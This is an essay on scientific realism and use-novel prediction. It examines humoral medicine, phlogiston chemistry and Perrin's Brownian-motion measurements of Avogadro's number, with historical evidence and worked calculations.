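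The story comes from Galen's own book about his successes, which probably leaves out some failures. Still, the timing of many fevers is predictable. *Malaria in Europe* reports that scholars now interpret the Hippocratic tertian and quartan fevers as malaria caused by two parasites, *Plasmodium vivax* and *Plasmodium malariae*. Anyone who had watched enough patients could learn these rhythms.

Physicians also gave advice on regimen, meaning diet, exercise and daily habits. *Regimen in Health*, another Hippocratic work, recommends bread, roast meat and a little strong wine in winter, to keep the body hot and dry. In summer it recommends soft barley cake, boiled meat and plenty of diluted wine. It advises people who want to lose weight to exercise before eating and have one full meal a day. Some of this advice is reasonable, though humours don't explain why.

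The theory of temperaments extended the same scheme to character. Explore Galen's *Greek Medicine before Galen* notes that the theory survives in words such as "melancholic" and "phlegmatic". One set of ideas therefore connected diet, weather, personality and illness, which helps to explain why physicians found it so convincing.

The Empiricists, one of the main medical schools of Galen's time, thought that medicine didn't need such a theory. They refused to speculate about the hidden causes of disease and relied on experience. Their rivals, the Rationalists, looked for these causes and based their treatments on them. *Rationalism, Empiricism, and Evidence-Based Medicine* criticises the Empiricists for depending on lucky discoveries, because they had no theory from which to develop new treatments. This resembles the objection that Craig's method is no use for discovery. But an Empiricist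 could learn that quartan fevers return on the fourth day as easily as a believer in black bile could.

### Louis counts the dead

Bleeding was among the most common treatments that humoral theory supported. Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century Paris physician, said he had bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy and his son twenty times for a fever. *Once upon a time, inflammation* quotes his verdict: "There is no remedy in the world that does so many miracles."

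Pierre Louis, another Paris physician, tried to measure the effect of bloodletting in the 1820s and 1830s. In *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), he asked whether patients bled early recovered sooner than those bled later, "other things being equal". The James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* describes his main comparison, for which he selected 77 patients with the same form of pneumonia, all previously in perfect health. Doctors had begun bleeding 41 of them in the first four days of the illness and the other 36 between the fifth and ninth days.

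The illness lasted about three days less, on average, in the group bled early, but more of that group died. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, a review from the period, reports 18 deaths among the 41 patients bled early (44%) and 9 among the 36 bled late (25%). Louis himself called the result "startling and apparently absurd".

These numbers do not prove that early bleeding killed people. A patient first bled on the sixth day had already survived for five days, so those who died fastest could only be in the early group. Louis considered a version of this problem, but found no difference in how severe the two groups' symptoms were. He also reported that patients over fifty were nearly twice as common among those bled on the first day as among those bled later. The samples were also small, and according to the James Lind Library, a modern analysis gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a difference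 at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the timing of bleeding made no difference.

Louis had no group of patients who were never bled, so he could not say whether bleeding was better than nothing. He concluded that it was useful only within narrow limits but still recommended it for severe inflammation of important organs. Others read his results more favourably. A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* thought a later series of his cases showed the benefit of bleeding more vigorously, whereas Louis credited an antimony drug. Brabin, in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, has since found that patients bled early recovered faster, although their average mortality was higher.

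Even a clear failure of bleeding would not have refuted the theory of humours, partly because doctors could recommend bleeding on the basis of different theories. Louis was arguing against François Broussais, who traced all fevers to inflamed organs and treated them with leeches. Broussais was so influential that France imported 42 million leeches in 1833.

A doctor can conclude from humoral theory that bleeding will cure a patient's pneumonia only by also assuming that the pneumonia comes from an excess of blood, that the right amount will be removed, and that the patient is still strong enough to benefit. If the patient dies, the theory may still be right, because at least one of these assumptions may be wrong. The same is true in modern medicine. An antibiotic that fails does not refute the germ theory of disease, since the doctor may have chosen the wrong drug.

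Bacteriologists, however, can check such an excuse separately, for instance by growing the bacteria in a dish and adding the antibiotic. A humoral physician had no independent way to measure how much black bile a patient contained. He inferred an excess from the illness and then used it to explain the illness.

### Was this success?

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists humoral medicine among the theories that were once successful even though some of their central terms referred to nothing. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked in a variety of explanatory contexts, has broad scope and has led to confirmed predictions. Humoral theory had broad scope, but Laudan does not say which of its predictions he considers confirmed.

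Critics reply that explanation is not enough. *The Machine Scientists*, an essay on realism and the history of medicine, argues that realists should count only use-novel predictions. By that standard, it says, humoral medicine may "arguably be excluded". The essay does not go through the theory's predictions, so they are worth checking.

Hippocratic physicians believed that fevers reach a crisis, a turn for better or worse, on certain days. The *Epidemics* gives one list of these days for illnesses that worsen on even days and another for those that worsen on odd days. Together the lists include every day from the third to the eleventh, although a crisis on a day from the wrong list was supposed to mean a relapse. One patient with a nosebleed worsened on the fourth day and reached his crisis on the fifth, but he did not relapse, as a strict reading of the lists would have predicted.

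Galen made the system much more precise. *From Critical Days to Critical Hours* (Miller, 2018) examines how he brought hourly timekeeping into it, and *Galen's Computation of Medical Weeks* (Heilen, 2018) reconstructs a seven-step calculation with fractions. But Galen got these intervals from arithmetic and the movements of the moon, not from the quantity of bile, so any correct predictions supported belief in the intervals but were not evidence for humours.

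Galen's use of Eudemus's urine seems closer to the kind of evidence a realist would want, because physicians read urine as a sign of what the humours were doing. However, *Pyrexia* suggests that he arrived at his theory of putrid humours partly by comparing the urine of feverish patients with stagnant liquids. If so, the appearance of urine in fever was one of the facts he built the theory from. Physicians had also been recording the appearance of urine alongside the outcomes of illnesses for centuries, so an Empiricist could have made the same forecast.

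The autumn peak in quartan fevers has the same weakness. *De Medicina*, a Roman medical work, mentions it as a plain fact about the season. *Nature of Man* used it as evidence that black bile causes these fevers, so the peak could not then count as a prediction.

He did make two predictions that look use-novel. One is that a quartan fever will be short if the patient catches it outside autumn and outside the ages of twenty-five to forty-five. This follows from his claim that black bile makes the fever last, and nothing suggests that he built the theory to fit it. But he adds an exception for patients who have another illness, and he reports no cases. The other prediction is that if the same man takes the same drug in each of the four seasons, his vomit will contain the most phlegm in winter, be most watery in spring, contain the most bile in summer and be blackest in autumn. He calls this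 the clearest proof of his theory. It is a good test that needed only four doses of the drug, but he does not say that anyone carried it out.

His best practical advice does not depend on whether humours exist. He argues that when many people catch the same disease at once, their diet cannot be the cause, because the disease strikes young and old, men and women, wine drinkers and teetotallers. The cause must be something they share, and he concludes that it is the air. He therefore tells patients to move as far as possible from the affected place, which would often have helped.

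So the critics are right to exclude humoral medicine, though "it explained without predicting" is not quite accurate. The theory had testable consequences that nobody had built into it, but no good evidence shows that they were correct. Humoral medicine's correct predictions came from experience of how illnesses usually go.

Laudan fairly replies that if realists define success too strictly, most of science will count as unsuccessful and they will have nothing left to explain. But some successes do pass the use-novelty test, as Mercury's orbit shows. The example of the creationist and the fossils also gives realists a reason to require use-novelty that does not depend on humours.

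The humours are also a problem for the sceptic who says that atoms differ from them only in explanatory power. If explanatory power means the range of things a theory can explain, humoral theory had a lot of it, even covering diet and temperament, which nineteenth-century atomic theory did not. The sceptic must mean something else, such as the number of correct predictions a theory makes about facts that weren't used to build it. That raises the question of why atomic theory makes so many of these predictions, which realists answer by saying that atoms exist.

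## Phlogiston: correct predictions from a substance that does not exist

Phlogiston is a harder case for realists than the humours. Humoral physicians and phlogiston chemists could both explain a great deal, but the chemists also correctly predicted facts they had not used to build their theory.

### Burning as the loss of something

The seventeenth-century German chemist Johann Joachim Becher taught that flammable materials contain a special kind of earth. Stahl adopted the idea and named the substance phlogiston, from the Greek word for "combustible". He thought that phlogiston escaping from a burning material produces the fire's heat and light.

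He explained what happens to heated metals in the same way. Lead kept hot in an open dish slowly turns into a dull powder, which chemists of the time called a calx. Stahl regarded this change, calcination, as a slow kind of burning. It followed that

metal = calx + phlogiston

Charcoal burns away almost completely, and Stahl thought it was nearly all phlogiston. In his theory, when a smelter heats a calx with charcoal, phlogiston passes into the calx and makes it metal again. The theory predicts that other things that burn should also turn a calx back into metal, and they do. Stahl described how the ash that forms on molten tin turns back into tin if someone stirs in tallow or resin.

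| Process | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | charcoal → a little ash + phlogiston | C + O₂ → CO₂ |
| Hot lead becomes a calx | lead → calx + phlogiston | 2Pb + O₂ → 2PbO |
| Charcoal restores the lead | calx + phlogiston → lead | 2PbO + C → 2Pb + CO₂ |
| Iron dissolves in dilute sulphuric acid | iron → dissolved calx + phlogiston | Fe + H₂SO₄ → FeSO₄ + H₂ |
| Iron displaces copper from a solution | iron + copper calx → iron calx + copper | Fe + CuSO₄ → FeSO₄ + Cu |

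In the first three rows, modern chemists say that a body gains oxygen wherever the phlogiston theory says it loses phlogiston. Andrew Pyle, writing in Nola and Sankey's *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000), points out that Lavoisier could produce many of his own explanations by making this substitution in existing ones. The Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman had already drawn up a table of how strongly different calces attract phlogiston. Reversing its order gave Lavoisier the table he needed of how strongly metals attract oxygen.

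Phlogiston also explained why a candle goes out under a glass. Air can hold only so much phlogiston, and once it is full the candle can't release any more. Metals resemble one another much more than their calces do, and the theory's explanation was that they all contain the same extra ingredient. Lavoisier, who treated metals as elements, could not say why they are alike. (Pyle replies that phlogiston chemists had the same trouble with the substances that attract phlogiston, such as earths and acids.)

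Most of phlogiston theory's successes were accommodations of facts already known. Stahl started from burning and smelting, so the production of metal from ore with charcoal was hardly a test of his theory. The theory did show chemists that burning, calcination and breathing are the same kind of process, which is true and far from obvious. But the evidence that troubles realists came later, from experiments on gases.

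### Lead from a powder and a gas

In 1766 the English chemist Henry Cavendish published experiments on inflammable air, now called hydrogen, a very light gas that bubbles off when metals dissolve in dilute acids. He found that a given weight of metal released the same amount of gas whichever acid he used, which suggested that the gas came from the metal. If a metal is calx plus phlogiston, and the calx stays in the acid, then the gas should be phlogiston.

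This led to the testable prediction that a calx heated in inflammable air would absorb the gas and turn into metal without any charcoal.

The English chemist Joseph Priestley, in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), described what happened when he tried it. He put minium, a red calx of lead, on a piece of broken crucible inside a glass vessel of inflammable air, with its open end in water. Then he focused sunlight on the powder with a large lens. It blackened and "ran in the form of perfect lead", while the water rose in the vessel because the gas was disappearing. In a more careful trial, 101 ounce measures of gas shrank to two. (An ounce measure is the volume of an ounce of water.)

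Priestley's measurements were good. Modern chemists write the reaction as PbO + H₂ → Pb + H₂O, which implies that making an ounce of lead uses about 116 ounce measures of hydrogen at room temperature. He estimated 100, "or perhaps something more", and measured 108 in one trial. For tin, the modern figure is about 404, and he reported 377.

Priestley did not confidently predict the result of this experiment, although philosophers often describe it as a triumphant prediction. He said he had "no fixed opinion on the subject" beforehand, and thought it more likely that the gas would leave something behind. He also had a hint of the result, having already seen hot inflammable air blacken glass that contained lead and largely disappear. Still, use-novelty depends on whether the result was used to build the theory. Stahl based his account of metals on work with furnaces, and Cavendish thought inflammable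 air was phlogiston because of how metals behave in acid, so neither needed to know what the gas does to a calx.

Priestley then tried other metals. Tin, bismuth and silver worked very well, and copper, iron and cobalt "tolerably well", but zinc, arsenic, antimony and manganese failed. The philosopher James Ladyman has remarked that the prediction fails for iron oxide. Priestley's iron came out as a black powder that a magnet attracted as strongly as iron filings. That doesn't settle the matter, since one oxide of iron is also black and magnetic, and Priestley himself did not think he had made perfect iron. But hydrogen can turn iron oxide into iron if it is hot enough and carries away the steam:

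Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

If the steam stays, the reaction can reverse, so Ladyman's remark is too strong. Zinc is a better counterexample. Charcoal turns zinc calx into zinc, so pure phlogiston should do this at least as easily.

The theory's other notable success came from Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish pharmacist. Phlogiston chemists thought that sulphur and similar non-metals consist of an acid and phlogiston. Pyle reports that Scheele therefore predicted that removing phlogiston from various substances would yield whole families of unknown acids, and that he then made these acids. Nobody had seen them before, so these were predictions in Popper's demanding sense as well as Worrall's.

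Realists therefore cannot dismiss phlogiston by saying that its supporters only explained what they already knew. If a few correct predictions of new results were enough to show that an entity exists, chemists in 1783 would have shown that phlogiston exists.

### The weight problem

Metals gain weight when they turn into calx. Chemists had known for a long time that some metals do, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a French supporter of phlogiston, showed that the effect is general. Modern atomic weights give the size of it for lead. If 100 grams of lead turn completely into the oxide PbO, the oxide weighs 107.7 grams. But if the lead has only lost phlogiston, then

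weight of phlogiston = 100 g − 107.7 g = −7.7 g

Priestley's own experiment raised the same difficulty in reverse. He expected the calx to become heavier as it absorbed inflammable air and turned into metal. He often tried to confirm this, but the heat always drove off some of the powder, so he could not weigh the result properly. The theory was right that the powder would become metal but wrong that it would gain weight, since 107.7 grams of calx yield only 100 grams of lead.

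Some chemists accepted that phlogiston has negative weight, or "levity". Although people now joke about this idea, it was worth considering because an old tradition held that fire naturally rises. Joseph Black, the Scottish chemist who had studied fixed air (carbon dioxide), took it seriously for some years. But it conflicts with Newtonian physics. If phlogiston has ordinary mass but gravity pushes it upwards, a pendulum with a metal bob should swing more slowly than one with a bob of calx. Pendulums show no such difference. Priestley rejected negative weight outright, and most phlogiston chemists did not rely on it.

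Guyton's subtler suggestion was that phlogiston was lighter than air and buoyed up the metal as a cork buoys up a fishing net. This is consistent with Newton's physics, but air provides far too little buoyancy. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, so to lose 7.7 grams of apparent weight the lead would have to displace over six litres more air than its calx does. A hundred grams of lead take up less than a hundredth of a litre. A chemist could also weigh the lead and its calx in a vacuum, where there would be no buoyancy.

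A better reply was that the metal gains something heavier as it loses phlogiston. Robert Boyle had proposed in the previous century that particles of fire pass through a vessel's glass and lodge in the metal. This was a reasonable guess until Lavoisier's experiments with sealed vessels showed that nothing with weight passes through the glass.

Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist, proposed that phlogiston stays in the calx, where it combines with part of the air to form fixed air. He had some evidence, because many calces do give off fixed air when heated. But if phlogiston never leaves the metal, its escape can't produce the heat and light of burning, which was one of the main things phlogiston was supposed to explain. Chemists who carefully removed impurities also found no fixed air in the calx.

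Cavendish gave the best reply in 1784, when he suggested that a metal gives up phlogiston and takes in water. Suppose for simplicity that phlogiston is just hydrogen. Then 100 grams of lead lose 0.97 grams of hydrogen and gain 8.69 grams of water, and the result weighs 107.7 grams, which is correct. Removing the hydrogen from water leaves oxygen, so adding water and removing hydrogen always gives the same weight as adding oxygen. Cavendish's actual view was slightly different, since he had come to think that inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston, but the weights balance on that view too. He saw how close his theory was to Lavoisier's and thought the choice between them would be "very difficult to determine by experiment".

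The gain in weight refuted Stahl's original, simple equation but not phlogiston itself. Chemists replaced the equation with several others that contradicted one another.

### Lavoisier's oxygen and Lavoisier's mistakes

Mercury was a different problem for phlogiston chemists. Its red calx turns back into shiny metal when heated alone, with no charcoal to supply phlogiston. On 1 August 1774 Priestley heated some with a lens and collected the gas that came off. To his great surprise, a candle burned in it "with a remarkably vigorous flame". He concluded that the gas was air with very little phlogiston in it, so it could absorb a lot from the candle. He called it dephlogisticated air.

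Chemists disagreed about where the mercury got its phlogiston. Priestley said that the red powder was not a true calx. The French chemist Pierre-Joseph Macquer said that mercury has more phlogiston than it needs and loses only the excess. Guyton pointed out that a chemist can turn mercury into calx and back any number of times, so the excess would have to be inexhaustible.

Lavoisier concluded from the experiment that mercury absorbs a gas when it becomes a calx and releases the gas when the calx becomes mercury again. He named the gas oxygen. The calx is heavier than the metal because it contains oxygen, and burning also combines a substance with oxygen. By 1777 he had applied this account to burning, breathing and calcination, but he could not explain why metals in acid give off inflammable air. Phlogiston chemists could explain that easily, and he put off a general attack on their theory.

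Lavoisier found the answer in 1783, when he heard that Cavendish had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and obtained their weight in water. He concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. A metal dissolving in dilute acid takes oxygen from the water, and the hydrogen escapes. This also explained Priestley's lead, because the calx gives up its oxygen, which combines with the surrounding hydrogen to form water. Priestley had missed the new water because his vessel already stood over water, but he found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

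Two years later Lavoisier staged a public demonstration in which he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron, collected hydrogen at the far end and compared the weights. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) recounts that he announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112, so the last six of his eight decimal places were meaningless. But his figures were close enough to support his main claim, that water is a compound of oxygen and hydrogen, and many of those present were convinced.

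Priestley wrote in *Experiments and Observations Relating to the Principle of Acidity* (1788) that he had at first accepted that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. But when he exploded the two gases together he found an acid, which he took to be the real product. French chemists varied the conditions and found that the acid appeared only when there was too much oxygen. With extra hydrogen and slow burning they got pure water. They correctly attributed the acid to traces of nitrogen in the gases.

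Lavoisier was also wrong about a good deal. He believed that every acid contains oxygen, whose name means "acid-former", so he expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid and tried more than once to find one. He was so sure of the theory that his table of elements included the "muriatic radical", the substance supposedly left when oxygen is removed from muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid, HCl). The acid contains no oxygen, as Humphry Davy later persuaded chemists, so the radical does not exist.

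Lavoisier also believed in caloric, a weightless fluid that makes things hot. In his view, oxygen gas consists of a solid or liquid base combined with a great deal of caloric. When something burns, the base joins the fuel and the caloric escapes as heat. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, lists facts known at the time that do not fit this theory. Burning charcoal gives out plenty of heat although its product is a gas, which should have kept its caloric. Gunpowder burns without any air, and the oxygen in it is already solid.

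Lavoisier's caloric, like phlogiston, does not exist, and the two substances were used to explain the heat of a fire in much the same way. The main difference was that Lavoisier placed caloric in the air instead of the fuel. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who accepted the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was still phlogiston, "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire". Both theories available to chemists therefore included a fictitious substance.

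### Did chemists give up phlogiston too soon?

Chang thinks philosophers have failed to explain why nearly all chemists quickly converted to Lavoisier's system because no such conversion happened. He lists holdouts such as Priestley and James Watt, others who sought a compromise or stayed neutral, and younger critics of Lavoisier. Among the younger critics, Davy considered reviving phlogiston for a time, and Thomas Thomson, who wrote a popular chemistry textbook, wanted chemistry to move beyond Lavoisier's theory without returning to the old one. Some chemists accepted oxygen to account for weight and kept phlogiston to account for what we would now call energy.

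Chang also questions whether Lavoisier's theory had the better predictions after 1783. Lavoisier inferred that iron left in water should rust and give off hydrogen, and it does. But Cavendish's theory implies the same thing, since iron that gives its phlogiston to water should turn the water into inflammable air. Lavoisier had not foreseen the result of Cavendish's experiment, and his account of water was a response to it. Chang is right, so use-novel predictions alone do not explain why chemists changed their minds.

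In a 2012 book he went further and argued that chemists should have kept both theories. He says that both were partly successful, though wrong by modern standards, and that work on phlogiston might have led sooner to discoveries about energy and electricity, including the electron.

Kusch answers with figures for France, where 45 authors had accepted the main claims of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 did so publicly during the 1790s. Six, or 8% of the total, continued to resist. Kusch also objects to Chang's list. Three of the people on it had died by 1786, and one of the supposed neutrals, Claude-Louis Berthollet, was among Lavoisier's closest allies and differed from him mainly about acids. The debate came several years later in Germany and Sweden, so a chemist there who was undecided in 1790 was not necessarily resisting the evidence.

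Pyle notes that leading French chemists abandoned phlogiston for Lavoisier's theory between 1785 and 1787, after the discovery about water, and cited the theory's new explanatory power. Kirwan had defended phlogiston in a book, and Lavoisier's group replied to it chapter by chapter. He gave up phlogiston in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment in which phlogiston and dephlogisticated air formed fixed air, as his theory required.

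German chemists argued about whether mercury calx gives off oxygen when heated. In 1790 and 1791 several defenders of phlogiston claimed that fresh calx gives off none, and that Lavoisier's samples must have absorbed moisture. Lavoisier's supporters found oxygen every time. The defenders then said that the oxygen came from water in the calx, and that none would appear if a chemist dried it properly. This demand was hard to meet, because they could treat any oxygen as a sign of poor drying. In 1793 Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt, a Berlin chemist, repeated the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, using some calx that his opponents had sent him. The oxygen he collected weighed as much as the calx had lost. Most of his leading opponents soon conceded.

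Kusch draws from this the sociological lesson that most people following the debate could not check the experiments and had to judge who was a reliable experimenter. Even if the experiments alone did not settle the question, he argues, chemists still had very good reason to trust Lavoisier's side. This is a sensible account of how people at a distance made up their minds, but it gives the experiments too little weight, since Hermbstädt's opponents had said in advance what would count against them.

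Simplicity was a weaker reason to prefer Lavoisier's theory than it looks. Pyle argues that Lavoisier explained burning with three ingredients where the compromise theories needed four, but Chang points out that the count changes if Lavoisier's separate substance of light is included. A better argument is that once the compromise theories had oxygen entering the calx, they no longer needed phlogiston to explain the weights. The chemists who kept phlogiston also could not agree on whether it had weight, passed through glass or had ever been isolated. Chang replies that this disagreement did not make any one of them irrational. This is fair to Cavendish, whose theory was coherent about weight. But his theory required inflammable air to contain water, and Kirwan objected that the gas keeps all its properties however thoroughly it is dried.

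It is also doubtful that chemistry would have gained what Chang expects if chemists had kept phlogiston longer. Kusch observes that the versions connecting it with electricity mostly conflicted with those of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley, so it isn't clear which theory chemists should have kept. Chang may still be right that a few more people should have kept working with one of them, because a false theory can lead to good experiments, as Priestley's work with lead and Scheele's with acids show. But that would only have justified using phlogiston in the laboratory, and by the mid-1790s chemists had little reason left to believe in it.

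## Atoms: the evidence that persuaded the sceptics

Phlogiston chemists never agreed on what phlogiston weighed, whereas atomists could estimate the relative weights of different atoms from early in the nineteenth century. For decades, though, nobody had a reliable figure for the weight of a single atom or the number of atoms in a gram. Most of the remaining doubters accepted that atoms exist around 1910, after several very different experiments had produced roughly the same figure.

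### Atoms as a way of keeping accounts

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight, and that compounds form when atoms join in small whole numbers. This explains a pattern in the oxides of carbon. Twelve grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide, or with 32 grams, exactly twice as much, to make carbon dioxide. If a carbon atom can combine with one oxygen atom or two, but never one and a half, the ratio has to be a whole number.

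A chemist could use this scheme without believing in atoms. Substances might simply combine in fixed proportions, with "atom" a handy name for a unit of combining weight. The scheme also left the relative weights of atoms uncertain. One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If water has one atom of each, an oxygen atom is eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, an oxygen atom is sixteen times as heavy. Weighing the ingredients cannot settle which is right. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), van Fraassen quotes the chemist William Wollaston, who complained in 1814 that such choices were "purely theoretical".

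Chemists filled the gap with further hypotheses. Amedeo Avogadro suggested in 1811 that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit proposed in 1819 that atoms of all solid elements need the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. A gram of copper needs about three times as much heat as a gram of lead, so it should contain about three times as many atoms, each about a third as heavy as a lead atom.

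These hypotheses did not always agree. When the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of vapours, Avogadro's rule seemed to make mercury atoms half as heavy as other evidence suggested, and sulphur atoms three times too heavy. By 1836 he was saying that he would erase the word "atom" from science if he could. (Chemists later worked out that mercury vapour consists of single atoms and sulphur vapour of large clusters, where Dumas had assumed pairs.)

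Physicists had their own use for molecules. In the kinetic theory, the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules and its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls. The theory explained a great deal, but it was wrong about how gases take up heat. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand than if its volume is fixed, and according to the theory the ratio of the two amounts is

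ratio = (n + 2) / n

where n is the number of independent ways in which a molecule can move. A hard, smooth ball can only travel in three directions, so n is 3 and the ratio is 1.67. For air the measured ratio is 1.4. If the molecules can also spin about three axes, n is 6 and the ratio falls to 1.33, which is wrong in the other direction. Ludwig Boltzmann could get 1.4 by setting n to 5, but nobody could explain in terms of ordinary mechanics why the other motions should not count. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Physicists resolved it only with quantum theory.

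### What Mach and Ostwald objected to

Scepticism about atoms in the 1890s therefore had scientific as well as philosophical grounds. Mach's objection was philosophical. He regarded atoms as mere labels, and is said to have asked people who talked about them whether they had ever seen one. Wilhelm Ostwald's objections were closer to physics.

Ostwald wanted to base physics and chemistry on energy. Physicists can measure the energy that goes into a machine and the energy that comes out, and he claimed that a science based on energy contained no hypotheses. Van Fraassen points out that this wasn't quite true, because Ostwald and his allies had to split energy into further quantities that were as hard to observe as atoms.

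Ostwald also argued that atoms could not explain why so many processes run in only one direction. The laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards, so in a world of only moving particles, he said in 1895, a tree could shrink back into a seed, which never happens. According to the second law of thermodynamics, no machine can do work just by cooling its surroundings. Ostwald thought this law held without exception, while atomists such as Boltzmann thought exceptions were possible but extremely unlikely.

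This is a disagreement about what people should observe, and Brownian motion bears on it. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, credits the physicist Louis Georges Gouy with recognising this in 1888. A grain denser than water, viewed through a microscope, sometimes rises. When it does, heat in the water has lifted a weight, which the second law forbids if it has no exceptions. We don't see this with larger objects because the odds against it grow so quickly with size. Perrin calculated that someone would have to wait far longer than the age of the universe for a one-kilogram brick to rise one storey this way.

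### From a jittering grain to the number of molecules

The botanist Robert Brown had described the motion in 1827. Each grain wanders at random and never stops. Gouy found that the motion is just as strong at night in the country as on a table shaken by traffic, and that changing the light makes no difference. Currents in the water were not the cause either, because neighbouring grains move independently. Other observers saw the motion in drops of liquid that had been sealed inside quartz for thousands of years.

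Atomists explained the grains' motion by saying that molecules of the liquid hit each grain from all sides. On a large object the impacts cancel almost exactly, but a small grain is hit slightly more on one side than the other, and the side changes from moment to moment. As an explanation of a known fact, this was no better than many that humoral physicians gave. It became much more testable in 1905, when Einstein calculated how far the grains should move.

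Earlier observers had tried to measure a grain's speed, but its path is so jagged that its apparent speed depends on how often someone looks. Einstein considered only the straight-line distance between where a grain starts and where it is some time later. For random motion, the average of the square of this distance grows in proportion to the time, so a grain typically gets twice as far in four minutes as in one. To find the rate, he imagined a force pulling grains through the liquid until just as many drift back by random motion as the force pulls forward. The drift under the force depends on friction, and the random spreading depends on the energy of the grains. Equating the two gives

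⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

where ⟨x²⟩ is the mean squared displacement along one horizontal direction, t is the time, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per degree), η the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of a grain. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen gas. Everything except N can be measured with ordinary laboratory equipment.

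Perrin started from a different consequence of the same idea. Air gets thinner with height, and its pressure halves about every six kilometres, because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion scatters them. If grains in water behave like very heavy molecules, they should thin out in the same way over a much shorter distance:

ln(n₀/n) = N × (4/3)πa³ × (ρ − ρ₀) × gh / RT

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains in equal volumes at two levels, h is the difference in height, ρ and ρ₀ are the densities of the grains and the liquid, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

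Perrin made his grains from gamboge, a yellow resin used as a pigment. He needed them to be the same size, so he spun them repeatedly in a centrifuge. In his most careful run, a kilogram of gamboge yielded a few tenths of a gram of usable grains after several months. He measured their radius in three ways, and the results agreed. The grains were difficult to count because they kept moving, so he used a pinhole to limit the microscope's view to a few at a time and took thousands of readings.

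In one series he counted 13,000 grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). At four levels 30 micrometres apart, their numbers were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, so they roughly halved at each step. Avogadro's number follows from the top and bottom levels:

1. The volume of a grain is (4/3)π × (0.212 × 10⁻⁶)³ = 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres.
2. The resin was 206.7 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water, so the weight of a grain in water was 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ × 206.7 × 9.81 = 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons.
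3. Raising it by 90 micrometres takes 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 90 × 10⁻⁶ = 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
4. The logarithm of 100/12 is 2.12, and RT at 20 °C is 2,437 joules per mole.
5. N = 2,437 × 2.12 / (7.28 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's own figure from this series was 7.05 × 10²³, and a better batch of grains gave 6.82 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. The formula uses the cube of the grain radius, so a radius 6% larger than he thought would account for the whole error in the worked example.

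The important comparison at the time was with 6.2 × 10²³, an estimate physicists had derived from the viscosity of gases. That estimate was uncertain by about 30%, but nobody had used resin grains to get it, so Perrin's result was a use-novel prediction. Perrin stressed that N would have come out close to zero if the grains had stayed evenly spread, and infinite if they had all settled on the bottom. The prediction was much riskier than the one that lead calx would turn into lead, because it concerned the size of an effect as well as its direction.

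Einstein's formula fared worse at first. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found that they moved nearly three times as far as the formula implied. French physicists concluded that Einstein had relied on some unjustified assumption. Perrin was struck by how little it took to change their minds, and concluded that physicists treat theories more as instruments of discovery than as demonstrations of fact. He and his students then tracked grains of known size. They varied the mass of the grains by a factor of 15,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125, and their values for N stayed near 7 × 10²³. Perrin never found out what had gone wrong in Henri's experiment.

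Perrin also tested Einstein's prediction that a grain should turn at random as well as wander. Nobody had studied this rotation before, even roughly. Ordinary grains turn too fast to follow and have no visible marks, so Perrin made resin spheres about 13 micrometres across, some with tiny flaws inside that he could track. From the value of N he already had, he expected a typical rotation of 14 degrees in a minute, and he measured 14.5.

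### Thirteen measurements of one number

Perrin ended his book by collecting values of N from his own work and that of others.

| What physicists measured | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.83 |
| Displacement of grains | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of grains | 6.9 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable | 7.5 |
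| Blueness of the sky | 6.0 (doubtful) |
| Light from a hot black body | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on small spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity: charge of the emitted particles | 6.25 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 6.4 |
| Radioactivity: radium used up | 7.1 |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 6.0 |

The thirteen values are not fully independent. Four come from resin grains, four from radioactivity and two from the way fluids scatter light, so it is fairer to count them as six kinds of evidence. Even so, the highest value is only 25% above the lowest.

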